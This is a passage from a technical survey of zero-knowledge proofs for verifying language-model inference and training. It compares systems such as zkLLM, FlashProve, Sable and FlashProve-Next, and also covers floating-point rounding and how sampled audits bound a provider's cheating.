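Published figures for well-known language models are available for four systems besides zkLLM. zkGPT uses sum-check on ordinary processors. zkPyTorch is a compiler that turns PyTorch models into circuits. ZKTorch divides a model into basic operations, proves each with a method designed for it and merges the proofs. VerInf is an open-source prover that its developers tested on the same 400-billion-parameter model as Anthropic's FlashProve.

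| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | About 4 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 192 processor cores | 148 s for 64 tokens | – | – |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | One processor core | 150 s per token | – | – |
| ZKTorch | GPT-J, 6 billion | 64 processor threads | About 20 min | – | – |
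| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One DGX Spark | 14.3 h for 1,000 tokens | 93.6 GB | 17.7 h |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB per request | 17 s |

These figures do not rank the systems, because the tests used hardware ranging from a single processor core to a data-centre GPU and differed in the number of tokens, the rounding of the weights and the part of the answer that the proof covers. Even for the same system and model, results vary with the setting. zkGPT's developers reported less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, while the 148 seconds in the table come from later tests in *zkComposer*. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the zkPyTorch paper does not describe its experimental setup. For another system, NANOZK, dcolley's *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026) lists a verification time of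 24 milliseconds, but this covers only one layer.

The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and wrote that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical when others had considered this impossible. According to noze, Attestable described its benchmarks on a single H100 as alpha results, and named the 16,000-token window and the use of integers for matrix products as temporary limits.

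### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops hash-based proof systems. The code is open source.

The test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is a *mixture of experts*. Some of its layers contain 128 sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects one of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. FlashProve's trace includes only the experts that ran, so the work on the trace grows with the number of parameters used.

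The proof also has to show that the router chose correctly, since a company could otherwise send tokens to the wrong experts. The router's choices depend on secret weights and could reveal something about them, so the proof hides the choices as well as the weights and intermediate values, but not the architecture.

The most detailed figures come from 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese article on the technical report. The team started from public weights that a third party had rounded to 4 bits, and converted them into an integer model. Committing to the converted weights took about 39 minutes. According to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one commitment covers about 16 million requests, so it adds negligible time to each request. A user downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, then an 18.78-megabyte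 proof for each request.

The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, nearly three times the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's memory and moves one segment at a time to the GPU, so the prover can run on one GPU and about 290 gigabytes of host memory.

FlashProve can prove up to 64 requests together. The requests share the data for checking the weight commitment, and the GPU works on parts of several proofs at the same time. Proving one request of 1,024 tokens on its own takes about 58 seconds, or 17.6 tokens per second. Proving a batch of 24 such requests takes about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second.

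These two measurements suggest that each batch takes a fixed 51 seconds or so, plus about 7.2 seconds per request. The fixed part probably includes moving and opening the weights, and GPU capacity that a single request leaves idle. By this estimate, a batch of 64 would reach 129 tokens per second. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a measured 123, although batches of this size do not run reliably on an 80-gigabyte card. Even an unlimited batch would reach only about 143 tokens per second, so larger batches cannot reduce the time per token much further.

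zkLLM took 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, all of them active. FlashProve takes 0.057 seconds for a single request and 0.009 in a batch, with 17 billion active parameters. That is an improvement of about 7 and 43 times respectively, part of which comes from the newer GPU. But a FlashProve proof is about 100 times as long and takes four times as long to check. zkLLM uses elliptic curves, whereas FlashProve relies on hashing, which Anthropic expects to remain secure against quantum computers.

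FlashProve uses an *interactive oracle proof*, in which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions of the prover's long messages. Hashing turns it into a non-interactive proof. Each proof contains about 2,000 sum-checks, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). Checking a proof takes 21 seconds with one processor thread and 17 seconds with 24.

### What the overhead measures

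Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than plain inference, based on zkLLM. Constantin's figure is much lower, but its significance depends on the baseline.

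孙 explains that the team compared proving with the prefill stage alone. The baseline was an 8-bit version of the model running on eight H100 GPUs with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Per GPU, proving 24 requests took about 72 times as long as the prefill for the same requests, and about 94 times as long when vLLM ran at the highest load they tested. These ratios imply that vLLM processed between 7,900 and 10,300 tokens per second on each GPU.

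Ordinary serving also includes generating the answer one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently than reading tokens in parallel. A long answer therefore takes more GPU time to generate than prefill would take for the same text. The proof covers both the prompt and the answer in one parallel pass, so its overhead relative to the total GPU time for serving a long answer should be lower than 70 to 95 times, although the published measurements do not show by how much.

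The throughput of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed only the first token after the prompt. In another test, the proofs checked every token of the answer, with no measurable difference in proving time. Counting only those answer tokens, the rate was about 39 per second.

Comparisons with earlier provers also depend on the setting. 杨 reports a 5,500-fold improvement, which is close to the ratio between FlashProve's 110 tokens per second and VerInf's 51 seconds per token. But VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine, while FlashProve used a data-centre GPU and a batch of 24. With a single request, the ratio falls to about 900, and the difference in hardware accounts for some of the remaining gap.

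A batched proof takes about 9.3 seconds of GPU time per request, which costs less than one cent at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. That may be acceptable for an important decision or an audit, but a provider that proved every request would need many times more GPUs for proving than for serving its users. It could instead prove a random sample. If the provider could not predict the selection when it answered, proving one request in a hundred would still give it a reason to behave honestly. This would take roughly 70% to 95% as much GPU time as prefill.

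### Checking the verifier

Anthropic's model Claude did much of the work on FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team turned to formal verification because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team stated and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in the proof assistant Lean. 杨 puts the Lean material at nearly 400 megabytes, or 95.2% of the repository.

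Lean checks every step, so people have to read only the definitions and the theorem statements. People must check these because a correct proof of the wrong statement would offer no protection.

FlashProve has two verifiers. One is a slow Lean program, which the team proved accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. It has no such proof, but Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. The C++ verifier could still have a bug that only a specially constructed false proof would trigger. A user who doubts an important result can run the Lean verifier as well.

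The prover has not been formally verified, so an undetected bug could compromise secrecy. If the prover reused random numbers or left some out, for example, its proofs could reveal information about the weights and still pass every check. Soundness does not depend on the prover's code, because the verifier has to reject false claims whatever program produced them. The company that owns the weights therefore has more reason than the user to inspect that code.

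Anthropic also warns that the paper's protocol, its Lean version and the running code may not match exactly. The repository includes an interactive tool for comparing them.

### Limits of the prototype

Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". FlashProve's clearest technical limit is its context window of at most 1,024 tokens, including both prompt and answer, which is too short for long documents or most work by AI agents. Proving longer contexts would take more time and also require a very different way of managing memory, because a full score matrix for 100,000 tokens has more than 9,500 times as many entries as one for 1,024.

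Proofs also arrive after the answers, because FlashProve's design lets the company respond to users without delay and create the proof afterwards on separate hardware. If an attacker has tampered with an answer, the user may act on it before the missing or invalid proof reveals the problem. If the attacker has used the answer to smuggle out secret information, later detection cannot undo the leak.

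The proof covers an integer version of the model. A company that runs the model for users in floating-point arithmetic may get slightly different scores, and a small difference can change which token ranks highest. The company would then have to serve the integer model or use a proof that allows for rounding differences.

A million proofs take up 18.8 terabytes, so storage would become a burden at scale. Recursion could shorten the proofs by using a second proof to show that the first one passes its check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) combines proofs recursively without a trusted setup. For FlashProve, the second proof would have to reproduce a check that takes a processor core 21 seconds, adding to the prover's work.

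## Proving how a model was trained

An inference proof ties an answer to committed weights, but it shows nothing about where the weights came from. A proof of training fills this gap. The company claims:

> I know starting weights W₀, a dataset D and final weights W_T that match the commitments c₀, c_D and c_T, such that the training rule turns W₀ and D into W_T.

The training rule is public and specifies the architecture, the number of steps, which examples each step uses and how each step changes the weights. The weights and the data form the witness. If the company later proves its answers against the same commitment c_T, the two proofs together link the answers to the data.

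### One gradient step as constraints

Training repeats one step many times. The model processes a few examples, a *loss* measures its error, and each weight changes slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss changes with each weight.

The two-input neuron from the earlier sections has the weights (1, 2) and turns the input (3, 1) into 25. Suppose the correct output in the training data is 24 and the loss is ½(y − 24)². One step then has three parts:

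1. *Forward pass.* As before, m₁ = 3, m₂ = 2 and y = (m₁ + m₂)² = 25, which takes three constraints.
2. *Backward pass.* The error is y − 24 = 1. By the chain rule, the loss reacts to the sum m₁ + m₂ at the rate g = 1 · 2 · 5 = 10, and to the weights at the rates g · x₁ = 30 and g · x₂ = 10. These three products take three more constraints.
3. *Update.* With a learning rate of 0.001, the new weights are 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 and 2 − 0.01 = 1.99.

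The new output is 4.9² = 24.01, much closer to 24. The update needs no product of two variables, but rounding the new weights to fixed-point numbers requires range checks for every weight.

In a dense layer, the forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weights. The backward pass needs two products of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer. A training step therefore has about three times as many multiplications as inference on the same examples. ReLU adds little to the backward pass, because its slope is the sign bit that the prover already has. Smoother activation functions need a second lookup table for their slopes.

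Updating the weights can take even more work. Language models are usually trained with a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight and divides one by the square root of the other. For the earlier layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs, one 32-bit division per weight would take ten million constraints, a hundred times as many as the forward products for one image. Processing more images per step reduces the number of division constraints per image. The prover also needs a new commitment after every step because the weights have changed, whereas an inference prover can use one commitment for millions of requests.

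### Fixing the rounding and the randomness

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order their parallel threads finish, and a small difference in one training step carries into the next. *ZKBoost* notes that ordinary floating-point training therefore has no unique record for a verifier to check against. The training rule has to fix the number format, the rounding and, for floating-point numbers, the order of additions. A rule that tolerated small errors instead would let a dishonest company alter the weights slightly at every step.

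Training also uses random numbers to set the starting weights and choose examples. A company free to pick these numbers might repeatedly draw a few slanted examples from an otherwise ordinary dataset, or try thousands of random seeds and keep the run with the behaviour it wanted. To prevent this, the company can commit to a seed before training begins, then combine it with a number that the verifier supplies after the commitment. A public formula then derives every random choice from the result.

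### Recursion

A training run might have 10,000 steps. The company could publish one proof per step, and the user would check that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. At one megabyte per proof, the user would have to download ten gigabytes.

Recursion replaces these proofs with one. The proof for step i shows that the step turns W_(i−1) into W_i and that the company knows a valid proof for all the steps from W₀ to W_(i−1). The proof can include the second claim because the verifier's check is itself a computation, so a compiler can write it as constraints and add it to the circuit for the step. The last proof then covers the whole run and is no longer than the others. Cryptographers call this *incrementally verifiable computation*. The prover can also work on many steps at once and merge their proofs in pairs.

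The drawback is that the proof for every step has to cover a verifier's check as well as a gradient step. In proofs that rely on hashing, this check can add thousands of hash operations, each requiring many constraints.

### Folding and relaxed R1CS

Nova, which Abhiram Kothapalli, Srinath Setty and Ioanna Tzialla published in 2021, does this with much less computation. It *folds* the constraints of two steps into one set of the same size instead of checking a proof at every step, so only the final set needs a proof.

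Ordinary R1CS doesn't allow this. For example, the constraint x · x = y has the solutions (3, 9) and (2, 4). Adding a random multiple r of the second solution to the first gives x = 3 + 2r and y = 9 + 4r. If r = 10, x² is 23² = 529, but y is 49. In general, x² = 9 + 12r + 4r², which has an extra cross term, 12r, and has 4r² where y has 4r.

Nova therefore adds a number u and an error vector E to the equation:

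(Az) ∘ (Bz) = u·(Cz) + E.

An ordinary R1CS is the case u = 1 and E = 0. To fold (z₁, u₁, E₁) and (z₂, u₂, E₂), the prover first computes the cross term

T = (Az₁) ∘ (Bz₂) + (Az₂) ∘ (Bz₁) − u₁·(Cz₂) − u₂·(Cz₁)

and commits to it. Then it receives a random r and forms

- z = z₁ + r·z₂
- u = u₁ + r·u₂
- E = E₁ + r·T + r²·E₂

Expanding both sides of the relaxed equation shows that the new values satisfy it whenever the two old sets did. In the example, u = 1 + r = 11 and T = 6 + 6 − 4 − 9 = −1, so E = −10. The equation holds because 11 · 49 − 10 = 529. The first entry of the new z is also 1 + r = 11, so u takes the place of the constant 1.

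Suppose the second solution is false, with 2² = 5. The folded y is then 59, and since 11 · 59 = 649, the error must be −120 for the sum to equal 529, so T must be −12. For a general r, T must be −2 − r, so a prover that commits to T before learning r can succeed for only one non-zero value of r.

The verifier does not need to see the vectors, because it can combine their Pedersen commitments in the same way, by raising one to the power r and multiplying it by the other. Each step's circuit therefore checks little more than two such operations, instead of a complete proof. All the steps must have the same matrices A, B and C, which suits training because every step runs the same program on different numbers. After the last step, the company produces one SNARK for the folded constraints.

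Folding reduces the work of joining the steps, but the prover still has to compute and commit to every intermediate value in every step.

### From logistic regression to language models

In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training. The proofs covered logistic regression, a single-layer model. *zkLLMPoT* reports that, for a model with about 1,000 parameters, their method took an hour to compute commitments and then ten minutes to generate a 350-megabyte proof.

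*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended this to deep networks with a system called Kaizen. It proves each complete gradient step and combines the proofs recursively, so the final proof is 1.63 megabytes however long the run is. For VGG-11, an image classifier with about ten million parameters, proving each step took 882 seconds. A short run of 1,000 steps would therefore take about ten days to prove.

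Systems for language models avoid much of this work by proving only fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, the company trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If G is the gradient for the combined matrix W + BA, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and that for A is BᵀG. The commitment to the frozen weights stays the same throughout fine-tuning.

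Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, tested proofs of LoRA fine-tuning on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their system, since renamed VeriLoRA, uses sum-check for the matrix products and lookups for softmax, the activation functions and their derivatives. On one A100 GPU, proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds, and commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of running the step without a proof. Each step used only one training example, and LoRA changed only one of the attention matrices in each layer. At these rates, proving 10,000 steps would take 14 to 29 days, not counting the commitments. VeriLoRA does not combine its proofs, so the verifier must check a separate set for every step, which takes 2 to 4 seconds each time.

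The forward pass in *zkLoRA* includes a residual connection around each layer's feed-forward block, but the formula for the backward pass omits it. If the code follows that formula, the proofs certify a different update from standard LoRA's. A valid proof can't expose this mistake, because it shows only that the company followed the rule as written.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) prove more about the training data in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. The company commits to a list of data sources, preprocessing steps and licences, and to quotas for how much of each source the training may use. The proof shows that every batch came from the committed data and respected the quotas. The sampling can be public, so that anyone can recompute which examples each step used, or private, so that the examples stay hidden. Recursion combines the proofs of all the steps, including their AdamW updates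 (a version of Adam), into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on texts of 2,048 tokens. This looks several times faster than VeriLoRA, but Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model and list two to four GPUs for the test, so the comparison means little. The approximations that made the proof possible also raised the model's perplexity, the usual measure of error in predicting text, by 2 to 3%.

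### Proving that training protected privacy

A company may also need to show that no single person's data had much influence on its model. Differentially private training limits this influence by shrinking, or clipping, each example's gradient if it is longer than a set limit, then adding random noise to the sum of the gradients. In the neuron, the gradient (30, 10) has length 31.6, so a limit of 10 would shrink it to (9.5, 3.2). The company has to prove that it did both steps, and it must not be able to choose the noise, since it could choose zero.

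An early system, Confidential-DPproof, needed about 100 hours for a logistic regression model with 41,000 parameters, and the verifier had to stay online throughout. According to Xia and colleagues, the newer VeriDP handles models with up to 11.2 million parameters and takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. One pass through 50,000 examples would therefore take about five hours to five days. Memory limits model size more than time does, partly because clipping requires a separate gradient for every example.

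### Checking the result instead of the run

For some models, a prover can show that training was correct without repeating it. *ZKBoost* does this for XGBoost, a widely used method for data in tables. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. At every branch, the algorithm splits the examples using the feature, such as income, and threshold that reduce the error most. Repeating this inside a proof would require hiding which examples go down which branch while the tree grows.

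*ZKBoost* starts from the finished trees. The prover runs all the examples through every tree and records which leaf each one reaches, then computes the gradient totals at every branch, working from the leaves to the root. It then shows that no other split would have been better and that the values at the leaves match the totals. The check succeeds exactly when the training algorithm would have produced the same trees. Once the prover has the scores after each tree, it can check all the trees in parallel. Dummy branches hide the shape of the trees.

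On three public datasets, a fixed-point version of XGBoost stayed within 1% of the ordinary version's accuracy. No earlier system covered XGBoost, so the speed comparison used random forests, a simpler kind of tree model. On these, *ZKBoost* was three to six times faster than its predecessor Sparrow. The shortcut of checking that a branch is the best available does not carry over to neural networks, because a network's final weights depend on the whole sequence of training steps.

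*zkLLMPoT* therefore audits only the finished model, not the training process. The company commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot train the model on them. The company then proves the model's average error on those texts, and the auditor accepts if the error lies in a range that the auditor set beforehand. The auditor can also compare the error on two groups of texts to look for unfair treatment, or measure it on a single text that the model may have memorised.

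The proving work does not grow with the number of training steps, because the proof covers one forward pass. For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, not timings of complete audits. The larger limitation is in what the audit proves, since a company that trained on forbidden data or stole the weights could also pass it.

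| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 10 min for the run | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million | 882 s per step | 1.63 MB |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion | 122–249 s per step | – |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model, size not reported | 17–31 s per step | 4–6 MB |
| VeriDP | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 s per example | – |
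| *zkLLMPoT* | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s per audit | 17–20 MiB |

### A proposal for frontier pre-training

None of these systems could follow the pre-training of a frontier model, which takes thousands of GPUs and months of work. Mauricio Baker and colleagues had estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would add an overhead of about 5 × 10^5 times the training itself. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design that would add only 2 to 10% to the cost of training. It saves this work by recording everything and proving only a random sample:

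1. *Before training*, the company publishes commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed description of the training step. The description stays secret. The auditor then picks a batch of data, and the company proves the complete first step on it.
2. *During training*, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer in every step. The company links these hashes in a chain, so it cannot alter them later.
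3. *On the network*, a device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic between the computers. Without such a witness, the company could invent records of a run that never took place.
4. *After the records are fixed*, the auditor picks random steps and random entries of their matrices. The company repeats those steps from saved weights and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the recorded hashes.

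The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a proof system for ordinary processor programs, with added circuits for frequent operations. During training, GPUs multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers (BF16) and add the products in 32-bit precision. The circuits check this same arithmetic by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits and checking the rounding. Checking one multiplication together with its addition takes about 90 constraints.

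The method is much better at catching widespread cheating than a brief intervention. The auditor checks 4,605 entries of a matrix. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance rises to 1%, and the auditor would almost always miss a single wrong entry among 33 million. The auditor also checks only some of the training steps. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest about 10,600 challenges, most of which check one operation. If the company cheated in one step, the auditor would have only about a 10% chance of picking that step.

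A limit on total computation is easier to enforce, because exceeding it requires many undeclared operations. Each proof can include a running total and show that it is below the limit. A company that secretly used twice as much data as it declared would have undeclared examples in half of its steps, and seven random checks would find at least one with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

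### What the 2 to 10% includes

The estimate is for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million. Most of the overhead, 1.6 to 8.2%, comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result. Hashing adds 0.5 to 1.5%. The suggested challenges would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the budget.

The earlier estimate of 5 × 10^5 was for systems that prove the whole computation, so the two figures correspond to different guarantees. Proving one complete step of the 405-billion-parameter model, with sampled entries, would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Doing this for all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

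Only the estimated slowdown from the fixed order rests on measurements of real training, and those used a much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama, on eight H100 GPUs. The slowdown grew from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for 8,192, so it might exceed the estimate for longer texts. Large models also split individual matrices across GPUs. The existing deterministic settings reduce the bandwidth for exchanging partial results between these GPUs by at least 64%, and the proposed replacement does not exist yet. A simple hashing program slowed training by 1.6 to 3.3%, and the estimate assumes a better one.

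The proving costs are calculated by assuming that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second and that each multiplication needs 90 constraints, although the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 150. The calculation also uses a batch of 2,048 tokens, while a frontier model processes millions per step. Every entry of a weight gradient is a sum over the whole batch, so checking real gradients could take much more work.

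Nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of 13 open problems and write that failure to solve it would force them to redesign the protocol. Hardware faults are another of these problems. A run of this size would probably produce between 100 and 1,000 silent calculation errors. An auditor could mistake them for cheating, or a cheating company could use them as an excuse.

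They expect a deployable prototype in about three years. The first version would cover only dense models in a single data centre, not mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data.

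## Floating-point models and integer proofs

In a finite field, every sum is exact, so the order of the additions does not matter. On a GPU it does, because of rounding. The 16-bit format BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. When 257 falls halfway between two of them, the rounding rule picks 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 in BF16 therefore gives two results:

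- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In a large enough field, both orders give 258. GPUs usually add in 32-bit precision, which makes the differences smaller but does not remove them. Solberg notes that the result can change with the GPU program and with the number of requests it processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, such a change can alter which one the model picks, and therefore the text from which it generates every later token.

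Most proofs avoid the problem by certifying a quantised, integer version of the model, which often predicts a different token from the original. Given the same preceding text, FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the two versions disagreed at about 15% of 334,705 positions. For *Sable*, Solberg measured 13.7% disagreement on Qwen2.5-32B. At that rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token answer would match completely less than once in a million times. A model's own answers are probably more predictable than the encyclopedia text in this test, so full matches should be more common, but a company could not rely on them.

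A company that serves the floating-point model but proves the integer one will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. These failures can also leak secrets, because they depend on hidden values inside the model. Song (2026) calculates in *FlashProve-Next* that even one failure per million responses would let an attacker learn something after about a million requests.

### Serving the integer model

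The mismatch disappears if users receive answers from the integer model itself. *Sable* takes this approach and fixes the rule for random token choices, so the proof covers every token of the reply. It proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across Solberg's tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer model.

The drawback is lower accuracy. Solberg compared *Sable*'s integer model with the original and with two common 8-bit versions, using a test of next-token prediction, a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of school maths problems (GSM8K):

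| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Same top token as BF16 | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integers (SmoothQuant) | 93.9% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| *Sable* | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

*Sable*'s model predicted a different token from the BF16 model at 13.7% of positions, but its rate of correct predictions fell only from 62.0% to 60.4%. Storing attention queries and keys with 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37% of the perplexity gap. Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

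A careless conversion to integers can ruin a model. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) replaced the non-linear functions of nine language models with lookup tables. With 16-bit tables, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B rose about 1,500-fold. The cause was the table for 1/√v, a function used in normalisation. At one point in the network, v ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so the table's 65,536 entries were about 1 apart, and 66% of the values of v rounded to zero. Using a 24-bit table for this function alone restored normal performance.

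### Emulating floating point exactly

A proof could instead reproduce every rounding step of the original model. Multiplying two field elements takes one constraint, but the method in *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (2023) uses about 3w constraints to multiply two floating-point numbers with w significant bits, or 24 for BF16. Addition is harder because the circuit first has to shift one number until the exponents match, and the size of the shift depends on secret values.

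Yoon and colleagues estimated that proving the seven matrix products in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token, would take 33.87 hours in floating point and 95 seconds in integers. At the floating-point rate, all 48 layers would take about 67 days. Floating-point proofs also needed 73 to 139 times as much memory. The team proved only eight output columns of each matrix and scaled up the times. They also used different proof software for the two kinds of arithmetic, which may account for part of the 1,300-fold difference in time.

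Even with a much faster prover, the company would have to use a fixed order of additions when serving users, as the BF16 training proposal does for training.

### Accepting results within a rounding bound

A more flexible proof would accept any result that rounding alone could produce. The error bound has to depend on the size of the numbers in the sum. A fixed percentage of the result does not work, because subtraction can magnify the relative error. In BF16, (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0 instead of 1, an error of 100%, although the GPU made no mistake.

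For 256 + 1 + 1, each of the two additions can introduce a relative error of at most 2^−8, so the total error is at most about 2.02. A proof can therefore accept both 256 and 258 but reject 250. Over a whole layer, however, such bounds become too large to rule out any result. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, Song found that the typical bound for a layer was about 10^88 times the change the layer makes to its input.

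FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic's FlashProve, therefore checks small blocks of computation separately:

1. *Publish the rules.* The company commits to the weights it actually serves, its number formats, any hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens and an error bound for each type of operation.
2. *Serve normally.* The model runs in floating point on the usual software, which also records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step.
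3. *Commit to the record.* After the answer is complete, the company commits to these values. A hash of the commitment and the answer then selects random blocks and random tokens.
4. *Prove the sample.* For each selected block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output lies within the error bound. For each selected token, it shows that the rule could have chosen that token, given the possible rounding errors.

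Every check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up across blocks. The commitment to the record also links the blocks, because each block's output is the same entry as the next block's input.

### How well the bounds fit real GPUs

Song tested 392,928 honestly computed blocks from two small models, and none exceeded its bound. The largest errors reached 99% of the bound. A further 1.85 million blocks from five models with up to 30 billion parameters passed.

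These results required a change to PyTorch's default settings, which allow the GPU to store some partial sums in BF16. With the defaults, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded their bounds, by a factor of up to 31, so an honest company using them could not have produced valid proofs. Switching to 32-bit sums and scores reduced serving speed by 1.2 to 2.7%.

Even with sampling, producing a proof still takes much longer than running the model. The full version, which checks 315 samples, took 3,878 seconds on a consumer GPU for a 152-token text on Qwen3-0.6B. That is about 1,000 times as long as running the model, and the proof was 150 megabytes. A newer version took 570 seconds on a larger GPU, about 103 times as long as running the model, and produced an 8-mebibyte proof that takes about 11 seconds to check. But this version uses only 153 samples and aims for a chance of undetected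 cheating below one in a million, compared with one in a trillion for the full version. Song has also not yet completed its zero-knowledge proof.

FlashProve's ratio of 70 to 95 is for a model more than 600 times as large, and is measured against prefill alone. Attention is one reason for FlashProve-Next's high overhead, since checking a single attention block can involve the keys and values of every earlier token. The largest model with a proof of a complete reply has 4 billion parameters, and that test used only six samples. To limit the overhead, Song suggests proving no more than 1% of responses.

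### What the default thresholds let through

FlashProve-Next divides its samples among three categories: computation for generated tokens, computation for the rest of the text, and the choice of tokens. Each category gets 105 samples in the full version. If half of a category is wrong, all 105 samples miss the errors with probability 2^−105. A company that made 2^64 attempts in private would still succeed with probability at most 2^−41.

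The guarantee does not apply below one half, so a company could skip just under half of the committed computation in a category, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every response without making the proved statement false. The samples would often catch smaller amounts of cheating, but the company can retry until they miss it. With 10% of a category wrong, about one attempt in 64,000 passes. Each new attempt needs little more than a fresh random number and a few hashes, so 64,000 attempts are easy. The newer version limits retries by letting the user or an auditor supply the randomness after the company has committed. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

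Song argues that the default is strict enough for the most likely forms of cheating, which affect nearly all of the computation. For example, secretly rounding the weights to 4 bits changed every matrix product in the tests. More careful cheating can be undercounted. A company that skips every other layer can record zeros as the inputs to the missing matrix products. The correct outputs are then also zero, so the checks pass. In one test, this saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation counted as wrong.

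Song now also counts a block as wrong if any block that feeds into it, up to three steps back, is wrong. Under this rule, Song gives the share of wrong blocks as 98.7% in one place and 38% in another. The 38% figure would still be below the default threshold.

Some shortcuts cause errors no larger than those from honest rounding. Attention gives many earlier tokens almost no weight, so leaving them out changes the result by less than the bound on rounding error. On texts of 32,768 tokens, a company that knew which tokens to ignore could save 52 to 55% of the computation. Recording one more number for each row of attention scores reduces the saving to 33 to 37%. These are upper limits, because a real company would first have to find the unimportant tokens without doing the full computation.

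### Proofs that are themselves approximate

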